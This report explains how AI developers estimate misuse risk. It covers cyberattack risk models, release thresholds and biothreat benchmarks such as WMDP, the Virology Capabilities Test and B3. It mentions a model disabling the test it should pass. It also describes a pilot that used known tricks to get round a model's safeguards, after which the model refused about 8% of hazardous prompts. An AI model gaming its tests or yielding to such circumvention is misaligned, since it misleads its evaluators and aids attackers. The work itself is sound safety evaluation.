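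### Why bottlenecks get priority

Most attacks involve several steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack has four steps, with these chances of success:

> 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success overall. If a model raises the chance of completing the first step from 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 10%. If it raises the chance of completing the second step from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises by only one eighth, to 2.25%. The overall chance grows by the same ratio as the chance of the improved step, so improving a step that already succeeds 80% of the time can raise the overall chance by at most a quarter. This arithmetic is behind NIST's advice to look for bottlenecks.

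The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real attacks often break this assumption. For example, if experts always complete two steps, amateurs never do, and there are equal numbers of each, then each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50%, because everyone who passes the first step also passes the second. A developer can avoid this error by asking for the conditional probability of each step, which is the chance of success given success at the earlier steps. In this example, the conditional probability of the second step is 100%, so the calculation becomes 0.5 × 1, which gives the correct 50%.

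A bottleneck also matters less when an attacker has another route. Suppose the attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of success of 0.1 and 0.8. The chance that at least one works is 0.82. If an improvement in the model raises the weaker route's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall chance rises only to 0.9, an increase of about a tenth. The same improvement multiplied the risk by five in the four-step chain.

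### An attempt to put numbers on cyber misuse

The most detailed published attempt to do all this with real attacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. The paper presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers who steal weapons designs.

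Murray and colleagues chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then prioritising those that were common in the past, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it favours familiar crimes. They acknowledge that an entirely new kind of attack would need a different approach.

In each model, the yearly harm is the product of four factors:

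> number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The example set out in full is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The first step was to estimate the harm without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert's review.

| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% |
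| Damage per successful attack | About $0.8 million |
| Total harm each year | About $102 million |

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, each conditional on the one before. The least reliable step is running malicious code on the victim's machines, at 50%, while gathering the data is among the most reliable, at 90%. A model that made the code execution step certain to work would double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while one that made data-gathering certain would raise it by only a ninth.

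Murray and colleagues also checked whether the baseline was believable. It implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. They found this plausible for skilled criminals in Russia, though low compared with the $1.9 million that one member of the LockBit gang allegedly extorted over three years.

Estimating how AI changes these factors was harder. No formula turns a test score into an estimate of harm, so the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting numerical judgements from specialists. The nuclear industry uses it for similar reasons.

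Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they assumed that criminals had a model able to complete it and estimated the effect on one factor at a time. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Each expert had to make 50 such judgements, covering five tasks for each of ten factors.

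This took so much work that the nine experts covered only the ransomware model for smaller firms. For all nine models, the researchers also used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

Finally, a computer drew random values from each expert's ranges many times and multiplied each set through the model, producing a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure. The table shows this spread for ransomware against smaller firms, based on the simulated experts.

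| AI available to criminals | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that can do even the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The high estimate in the first row is about 200 times the low one. Even the estimated number of criminal groups ranges from 4 to 58. The ranges for the two levels of AI overlap almost entirely.

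The real uncertainty is probably wider still. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large, and disagreed more among themselves. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of its difficulty.

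Another problem is that neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), although several of the attacks depend on it. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench because it includes cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on a victim to pay. They concede that this connection is weak, and an expert who predicts negotiating skill from a cryptography puzzle is mostly guessing.

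### What the cyber models say about priorities

The risk models are more useful for comparing threats than for predicting losses. In seven of the nine, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm, and the simplest attack, invoice fraud by an amateur, showed the largest increase. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about the people to deceive. Among the other attackers, AI did not consistently help the weaker ones more than the stronger ones, or the reverse.

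No single factor dominated either. The number of attacks per attacker, which rises in NIST's 20% example, was never the largest cause of change. The simulated experts explained that more attacks bring a greater risk of arrest and that attackers may lack the infrastructure to run them. This suggests that time saved is a poor guide to added risk unless the developer also considers what else limits the attacker.

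A ranking from these models still needs checking. The estimated harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies went down when attackers used AI. Part of this decrease could be real, since unreliable tools might mislead a skilled team. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. When a range has a long tail of very high losses, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. A developer who ranked threats by these averages might put espionage last because of how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

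The models also omit factors that a developer would need to decide whether to release an AI. They assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, so safeguards have no effect on the result, and that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that chance were 10%, the harm attributable to the AI would fall by roughly 90%. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, and hope that publishing them will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

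### Should a risk estimate decide a release?

NIST's first draft of AI 800-1 called for risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. For instance, a company might decide not to release a model that adds more than $200 million a year to the cost of ransomware.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, objected to using such limits to decide whether to release a model. In GovAI's comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) recommended that NIST speak of "thresholds" more broadly and include capability thresholds. They still wanted developers to estimate risk, and asked NIST to explain how to make the estimates and to recommend that developers validate them.

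Deciding by risk estimate alone can go wrong because the outcome may depend on which estimate someone chooses. For example, with a limit of $200 million in total yearly ransomware losses, the most likely estimate for the October 2025 models ($103 million) would be acceptable, but the high estimate ($1.75 billion) would be far above the limit. A company that wants to release its model has an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure. A claim such as "the model can break into a defended network without help" is much easier to check, because an outsider can run the test again.

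Murray and colleagues argue for risk thresholds. A capability threshold does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough. Separate capability thresholds would also miss any capabilities that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In their view, expected harm is a more concrete basis for agreement among regulators, who already use it in fields such as nuclear power. A regulator could weigh an extra $200 million of ransomware losses against a model's benefits, but could not easily do the same with a test score.

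In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, advise developers and governments to aim for good thresholds instead of waiting for precise estimates, because data are scarce and AI changes quickly. They recommend setting thresholds in advance so that developers prevent intolerable harms instead of only responding to them. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

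Any capability threshold rests on a judgement about risk, because a company must have some reason to worry about one ability more than another. If the company never writes that judgement down, nobody can challenge it. On present evidence, it makes sense to use risk estimates to help choose which capabilities need a threshold and how strict each threshold should be. Tests of those capabilities can then inform the decision about release. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 200 is too weak to settle that decision by itself, but it can still show that one step in an attack matters more than another.

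### How OpenAI chooses which hazards to track

OpenAI makes this choice with five criteria in its Preparedness Framework. It tracks a category of capability, and sets thresholds for it, only if the hazard meets all of them:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely enough to indicate the potential for that harm.
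- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the same outcome was not possible at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

Three of these five criteria resemble NIST's factors for chemical and biological threats. "Severe" corresponds to severity, "net new" is close to counterfactual effect, and "plausible" partly overlaps with the likelihood of overcoming a barrier. The table applies all five to biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks, and to sexual abuse imagery, which it does not. The judgements in the table are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.

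| Criterion | Biological weapons | Sexual abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a model could guide someone through laboratory work | No path to harm on OpenAI's scale |
| Measurable | Yes, through tests of knowledge and trials with people | Partly: testers can use legal images of adults as a substitute |
| Severe | Yes: an epidemic could kill thousands | No, by OpenAI's definition |
| Net new | Yes, for a novice | Partly: it was possible in 2021 but took more skill |
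| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall a contagious disease | Yes: victims cannot recover every copy |

Sexual abuse imagery fails OpenAI's criteria mainly because it does not meet the required scale of harm. People are already using AI to make it, so a ranking that gave more weight to likelihood would put it near the top. A company can still forbid such imagery under its usage policies, but the framework that can delay a release does not cover hazards that fail the criteria.

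The severity threshold also excludes many cyberattacks. The highest estimate for ransomware against smaller firms was $2.9 billion a year, far below the threshold of hundreds of billions. OpenAI's decision to track cybersecurity therefore makes sense only if the company is considering worse attacks or adding up the harm from many kinds of attack. The criteria do not specify how broad a category should be, and a broad category meets them more easily than any single threat within it.

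Requiring that a hazard be measurable is practical, because a capability threshold is of little use if nobody can test for the capability. But the requirement could keep a serious hazard off the tracked list, however dangerous it is, because nobody has yet built a good test. OpenAI's research categories partly address this by covering such hazards while the company works on ways to measure them.

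## How a threat is turned into benchmark questions

A threat profile describes what an attacker has to do. To find out whether a model would help, evaluators must turn that description into questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For the gang that wants to attack a hospital, evaluators could copy the hospital's software onto an isolated computer and tell the model to look for flaws. They can't do the equivalent for a biological weapon. NIST warns in AI 800-1 that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. Most tests are therefore substitutes, and what a score means depends on how the substitute relates to the real act.

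### Five relations between a test and the misuse

NIST distinguishes five such relations between a test and the misuse. The test may closely match the misuse. It may be a safe proxy, which is a harmless task of about the same kind and difficulty (not to be confused with a proxy model). It may also cover one subtask of the misuse, be a different task that needs similar skills, or be an easier task. The table applies these relations to the invented company that fears its model will find flaws in hospital software. The table's examples and interpretations of results are illustrative.

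| Relation | Example of a test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | Find flaws in an isolated copy of the software that hospitals use | The model can very probably do the harmful task | It very probably can't, if the testers got its best performance |
| Safe proxy | Find flaws that testers planted in a made-up program of similar size | It can probably do the harmful task, if the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones | It probably can't, if the planted flaws are no harder than real ones |
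| Subtask | Work out which parts of the program handle data from outside | It can help with one step | The attacker must do that step some other way |
| Similar skills | Repair ordinary bugs in large programs | It may have the dangerous ability, but the evidence is indirect | Mild reassurance |
| Simpler task | Find a common type of flaw in twenty lines of code | Very little | It almost certainly can't do the harmful task |

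The relations overlap. For example, finding a flaw in twenty lines of code is a simpler task that also needs similar skills. Evaluators need to say which relation they are relying on, because the same score supports different conclusions under each. NIST suggests that every evaluation include a written analysis of how the tasks relate to the capabilities and the misuse risks, including any uncertainties. An auditor could usefully read this analysis before looking at any score.

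A test can also be too hard. When a red team (people who play the attacker) works on a proxy task, NIST wants the task to be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the planted flaws were more obscure than the ones in real hospital software, a model could fail the test and still be useful to the gang.

### Why cheap tests came first, and why they now settle less

NIST's advice to start with cheap tests relies on the last row of the table, where a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. An easy test is given to all of them, and 198 of those 200 pass, but only 80 of the other 800 do. The test clears the 722 models that fail, two of them wrongly, so evaluators need expensive tests for only the other 278.

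Now suppose that all models get better at the basics, so that 760 of the 800 harmless models pass as well. Failing the test is still fairly reassuring, but only 42 models now fail. Of the 958 that pass, 198 (21%) are dangerous, compared with 20% of all the models tested.

Something similar happened in biology when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang, the best models scored within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts on questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The open-weight model scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model. When models score this close to experts, a developer can't use the test to rule out the ability.

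Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim seems too strong for a weak model that fails the easy tests, but about right for one that passes them all. In the same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached its next threshold.

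The Abu Dhabi company G42 still plans to screen models with inexpensive tests first. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses public benchmarks for preliminary biological evaluations. The in-depth evaluations compare a model's answers about weapons with experts' answers and, more ambitiously, have people do safe laboratory work with and without the model. If most new models pass the public benchmarks, most will also need the in-depth evaluations, and the preliminary stage will save G42 very little.

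### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

One of the public benchmarks that G42 names comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about knowledge close to them, reasoning that a model with the neighbouring knowledge probably has the hazardous knowledge too. This made the questions safe to publish, and the multiple-choice format made them easy to mark. WMDP came into common use, and *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI agents in biology, still chose it as the most standard point of comparison.

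High scores on WMDP did not mean that a model gave people much help, at least at first. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, earlier research found that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone. One likely reason is that the questions are multiple choice, while a real attacker faces open-ended problems. But those results are from 2024 or earlier. In more recent work by Scale Labs and its partners, non-experts with AI models outperformed trained experts on several biology benchmarks.

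The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Dozens of virologists with PhDs contributed to its 322 questions, many with images. The questions are about troubleshooting, which relies on tacit knowledge. Anthropic notes that a capable model might help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, which a website can't do.

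Götting and colleagues also tested virologists with internet access, who averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. Without the expert baseline, 43.8% would look like a poor score.

The result is good evidence that a novice could get advice from a model that would otherwise require a specialist, but it doesn't show that o3 is a better virologist than the experts. Experts in a laboratory can look again, repeat a step or ask a colleague, which the written test doesn't allow. Their low average may also partly reflect the marking, because many questions require the test-taker to pick out every correct statement from a list. In NIST's terms, the test covers a subtask. It doesn't measure whether a novice could reach the stage where they needed the advice, or carry it out.

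### Building questions from the steps of an attack

Neither benchmark covers an attack from start to finish. The most thorough published attempt is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, from the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. They described it in three papers in December 2025, and it covers only bacteria so far.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) criticizes older benchmarks partly for scattering their questions across a subject instead of grouping them by what an attacker has to do. Two models could each answer 25 of 100 questions correctly, one getting scattered questions right and the other getting all 25 that together explain how to complete one task. Their scores would be the same, but only the second model would give an attacker complete instructions for a task.

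Scattered questions can also exaggerate progress. If 20 questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a new model that has learned it may gain 20 points at once.

The older benchmarks also fail to account for who is asking. A state that wants to modify an organism will ask detailed questions about advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell will ask how to obtain or produce something much simpler. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP leans towards the questions of sophisticated attackers. They argue that low-skilled attackers matter at least as much, because they are more likely to attempt an attack, gain more from a model's help and can still do substantial harm. However, low-skilled attackers' questions may look exactly like those of an innocent beginner.

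The older benchmarks also concentrate on biology, although an attacker has other problems, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. Ackerman and colleagues also include the decision whether to attempt an attack, which adds NIST's motivational barriers.

The remedy is a hierarchy with five levels. To avoid repeating any biological item, the table applies the levels to the hospital gang.

| Level | Meaning | Invented example |
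|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity in the attack | Get into the network |
| Element | A part of the category | Study the target's systems |
| Task | A specific activity within the element | Find out what software the hospital runs |
| Query | Something the attacker would need to ask | Which record systems do hospitals of this size use? |
| Prompt | The exact words that the tester gives the model | "List the patient-record systems most common in hospitals with fewer than 200 beds." |

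The real hierarchy has nine categories, which run from the decision to seek a biological weapon, through production and delivery, to operational security. Every prompt belongs to a task, element and category, so an evaluator can trace a worrying answer to the step it would help with, and can add up results at any level to see where a model helps most.

The most obvious weakness is that the hierarchy comes from people who have never carried out such an attack, as Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge. They had to rely on past cases and deduction, and a determined attacker may think of a route they did not.

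### From 7,000 candidates to 1,010 prompts

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources for the prompts themselves: web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and a search through existing benchmarks. Together these produced more than 7,000 candidates, each linked to the hierarchy. The team removed duplicates, tested whether each remaining prompt could reveal uplift, and checked quality. Uplift is the advantage that a model gives over other sources of information, such as a search engine. The 1,010 prompts that remained make up the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3.

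The uplift check is the most distinctive step, because it brings NIST's idea of marginal risk into the choice of questions. The team kept a prompt only if someone with ordinary search tools could not easily answer it. There were four acceptable reasons:

- the information might not be on the web at all
- the question needed analysis that a simple search would not provide
- the information was probably available but could take hours to find and put together
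- an ordinary search gave an inaccurate answer

Even a single good answer on B3 is therefore some evidence of added risk. A correct answer on WMDP doesn't provide that evidence, because it may be one that anybody could look up. But the four reasons are not equally serious. Saving a patient attacker three hours of reading helps him much less than telling him something he could not have found. The filter also depends on the search tools of the time, so a prompt that passed when the team tested it may not pass with a newer search engine.

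B3 uses the names of dangerous bacteria, whereas many benchmarks substitute a harmless species. Ackerman and colleagues object to substitution because a model's ability with a harmless species may be a poor guide to its ability with a dangerous one. There is less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen, but more about its history as a weapon. The team can take the risk of naming dangerous bacteria partly because B3 has no answer key that someone could steal.

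### What the pilot found

Because there is no answer key, people have to mark the answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on one unnamed open-source model. The researchers used known tricks for getting round the model's safeguards, to get as many answers as possible to mark. The model refused only about 8.1% of the prompts. Ackerman and colleagues say a safe model should refuse most of B3 even when such tricks are used. They had 942 answers after removing some nonsensical ones, which included cases where the model sometimes mistook the bacterium Brucella for Brussels sprouts.

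Fifteen experts each marked between 200 and 400 answers. They included microbiologists, biosecurity specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. They scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard. The paper calls the hazard scale "safety", although a higher score means more danger. The experts also judged how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it.

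The team counted how many answers reached a cautious threshold of 6 and a more tolerant one of 8. It then combined the scales in two ways. An answer counts under "either" if it is hazardous, or if it is accurate and complete, and under "both" only if it is all three.

| Measure | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
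| Either | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Both | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model's answers were mostly right but left a lot out. They averaged 4.75 for completeness on the experts' scale, where a 4 means that an answer has some of the relevant steps but is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task. Ackerman and colleagues treat "either" as an upper bound on the risk and "both" as a lower bound, and conclude that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk despite its weak safeguards.

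That conclusion depends heavily on how the team summarised the scores. At the cautious threshold, the upper bound is nearly five times the lower one. The team converted these measures and a weighted risk score into school grades of C, A and A, and averaged them to a B+. The grades are generous, since the model got an A for hazard even though 17.8% of its answers reached the cautious threshold. The team suggests that a developer could use the grades to decide whether to release a model, for example by holding back one that falls to a C.

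An average also poorly suits a hierarchy meant to show which steps a model makes possible, because an attacker doesn't need good answers on average. Only about ten answers, or 1%, reached 8 on all three scales. Their importance depends on whether they belong to ten unrelated tasks or complete one, which readers can't tell because the pilot reports results by category, the broadest level.

Expert marking limits how often anyone can repeat the exercise, although it costs much less than a full red-team study. Machines could do some of the marking. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that an automated grader can match human experts on models from the time of GPT-4. But this grader works from a rubric listing what a good answer contains, so for B3 someone would have to write the kind of answer key that the team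 deliberately left out.

### What outsiders cannot check

Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because publicising such a low refusal rate could direct malicious people to the model. They also didn't list the most dangerous answers. Both decisions are reasonable, but several of the published figures conflict, and readers have no way to resolve the conflicts.

The overall share of answers that count as "either" at the cautious threshold is 47.6%, yet the shares for the nine categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The overall figure fits the stated definition, while the category figures seem to count answers on accuracy alone. The difference changes the grade from a C to an F. The paper also reports that 124 answers exceeded the cautious threshold on the weighted risk score. That would be 13% of 942, but the paper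 gives 10.1%.

The formula for that score has a similar problem. As printed, it multiplies a part for hazard by a part for accuracy and completeness, which would give a typical answer roughly 300 points. But the reported average is 33, and the thresholds are 55 and 70. These numbers make sense only if the team added the two parts, each worth up to 50 points. A perfectly accurate and complete answer with no hazard would then score 50 before adjustments, just below the cautious threshold of 55.

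The pilot's general finding may still be right, since the individual scales consistently show accurate but incomplete answers. But a developer should not adopt the grades as a release rule until someone with access to the data has recalculated them.

### Using benchmarks that already exist

Few developers will write 7,000 prompts. It is less work to decide which stage of an attack each existing benchmark represents. In its 2025 risk report, Shanghai AI Laboratory assigned benchmarks to stages of a risk chain and compared the models' results with thresholds.

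Most of the models exceeded the laboratory's threshold for access to dual-use biological knowledge, and their safeguards against misuse were insufficient. In another test, the average error rate of frontier models was already close to the threshold, although the testers had made little effort to elicit the models' best performance. The laboratory suggests that more effort might have taken the models past the threshold.

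Assigning benchmarks to stages has an advantage over reporting a single score because the developer must say what each test is for. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents in biology, similarly recommends designing new tests so that the tasks correspond to steps on a path to harm. Together, the results then help estimate whether a model could manage the whole path.

A developer who relies on existing benchmarks can test only the stages those benchmarks cover. WMDP could represent background knowledge and the Virology Capabilities Test could represent laboratory troubleshooting, but neither would cover obtaining materials or avoiding detection. If the developer then reports only the stages with scores, the whole chain looks better tested than it is. Each benchmark also keeps its own limits, so a multiple-choice test assigned to the production stage still measures only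 whether the model can pick the right answer from a list.

Thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that its assessments could be obsolete within months because models may change so much between rounds of testing. Once most models exceed a threshold, it no longer helps a developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards.

### What the questions leave out

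Even a benchmark designed to cover the whole attack can test the non-biological steps only lightly. Ackerman and colleagues criticised older benchmarks for neglecting these steps, but judging by the percentages in their own pilot, only about 29 of the marked answers concerned operational security and about 18 concerned ways of enhancing an attack. With 18 answers, a single one changes the category's score by more than five percentage points. The team found no drastic differences between categories, but it had too little data on the smallest ones to detect any.

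*BioVeil MATRIX* similarly criticizes the framework for concentrating on tasks and lacking both an explicit scale of escalation and a view of the whole life cycle of misuse. The life cycle criticism seems a little unfair, since the nine categories run from the first decision to the attack itself. The point about escalation is stronger, because the experts marked each answer separately and the results can't show whether a model would take someone from a vague question to a workable plan over a long conversation.

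Hands-on skill is harder to test with written questions, because a person can get a delicate procedure wrong many times even after a model has explained it. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, points out that operational barriers also remain. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous capability to appear gradually, along a spectrum of uplift, rather than at one clear line. If that is right, a pass mark on a question set is a convenient way to decide when to test further, but it does not define danger well. Measuring hands-on skill requires laboratory trials with people.

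Benchmarks also tend to lose the differences between attackers, even when their designers try to keep them. The B3 pilot reports results by category and by the reason for including each prompt, but not by type of attacker. The experts estimated how likely a "general user" would be to accept an answer, and that user might not match either the trained microbiologist or the novice in a threat profile. An answer that skips the basics could give the microbiologist everything they need without helping the novice at all.

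One simple improvement is to label each prompt with the attacker it represents. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, records a presumed skill level of low, medium or high for every prompt. A developer can then see whether a model refuses the expert's questions but answers the beginner's. Three levels are crude compared with Zhang's six attributes, and a lone student differs from a funded group in more than skill, but the labels would be enough to connect a test result to the right threat profile.

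## How a benchmark is run, scored and reported

Two teams can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores. One may allow ten attempts at each question and the other only one, or one may count a refusal as a failure while the other leaves it out of the score. NIST covers these choices in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, its January 2026 draft on tests that software marks without a person judging each answer. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI, and outside evaluators.

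The table applies each of the draft's nine practices to the invented company that wants to know whether its new model can find flaws in hospital software. The decisions are illustrative.

| Practice | Decision in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objective | Measure whether the model finds a flaw at least once in twenty attempts |
| 1.2 Select a benchmark | Use 100 unpublished programs, each with one planted flaw |
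| 2.1 Design the protocol | Turn off the model's safeguards and block the internet, but supply offline reference manuals |
| 2.2 Write the code | Number every version of the test |
| 2.3 Run the test and track results | Try five programs first, then keep a full log of every attempt |
| 2.4 Debug | Read the failed attempts and count refusals separately |
| 3.1 Analyse the results | Give a confidence interval with every score |
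| 3.2 Share details and data | Publish the settings and scores, but show full transcripts only to an auditor |
| 3.3 Qualify the claims | Claim only that the model finds planted flaws in programs of this size |

### Choosing what to measure

Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should start by recording which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. The intended use affects even basic choices about scoring. According to a passage of the draft quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

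Suppose the model finds a certain flaw in one attempt out of twenty. Its average score on that program is 5%, which sounds harmless. But if each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, the chance of at least one success is 64%. That figure is the better guide for a gang working on its own copy of the software, while the 5% is the better guide for one already inside a monitored network.

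When evaluators choose a benchmark, they record whether it measures the ability itself or a proxy for it. They also need to check that the task suits automatic marking. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with answers that software can verify, and less effective for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Automatic marking therefore suits finding a planted flaw, whose location the evaluators know, better than negotiating a ransom.

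*Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and gives more practical advice. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and look for a human baseline. Without a baseline, the company could not say whether finding half of the planted flaws was impressive.

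### Running the test

Under NIST's four design principles, a test should allow comparison between models, resemble real use, control costs, and get good performance from the model. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same instructions makes comparison simple, but the instructions may suit one model and confuse another. The International Network partly resolves this conflict by requiring that every model be scored the same way, while letting evaluators vary the instructions when they want to measure each model's best performance.

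Internet access raises a similar problem, because a real attacker would have it but a model under test might use it to look up the answers. NIST treats the decision whether to allow it as particularly consequential. Offline manuals are a reasonable compromise for the invented company, since they give the model ordinary reference material and keep the unpublished programs from leaking.

Evaluators who adjust their instructions to raise the score should do so on different questions from the ones used for the reported score. Otherwise they may find wording that works only on those questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the final score, though it says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

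The log of a benchmark run should identify the model version, the settings and the company that ran the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. For example, one provider may have compressed the model to save money, and the original could pass a hazardous-capability test that the compressed copy fails.

Debugging deserves more attention than its place near the end of the list suggests. An automatic marker may give a model zero for refusing, misreading the instructions or putting a correct answer in the wrong format, just as it would if the model lacked the ability being tested. When another AI model does the marking, the network wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also look for undeserved passes, such as when a model disables the test it was supposed to pass.

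### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Suppose the company's model finds the flaws in 50 of the 100 programs. The uncertainty in that score depends on what the company wants it to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

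Take a model that always solves the same 50 questions and never solves the other 50. However often the company repeats the test, the score is 50%, so the benchmark accuracy is exactly 50% with no uncertainty at all. But another 100 questions of the same kind might have included 45 that the model can solve, or 56. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such set to another, is:

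> √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 0.25 is the variance of a score that is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

More attempts at the same questions would not narrow that interval. They would help with a different model that has a 50% chance on every question, because its score varies from run to run. The draft of AI 800-2 recognises both sources of variation, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, and treats them as additive. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the standard error of generalised accuracy is:

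> √(B/n + W/(n × k))

*B* is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, *B* drops out because the questions are fixed.

| Standard error with 100 questions | Always solves the same 50 | Has a 50% chance on each question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one attempt each | 0 | 5 points |
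| Benchmark accuracy, ten attempts each | 0 | 1.6 points |
| Generalised accuracy, one attempt each | 5 points | 5 points |
| Generalised accuracy, ten attempts each | 5 points | 1.6 points |

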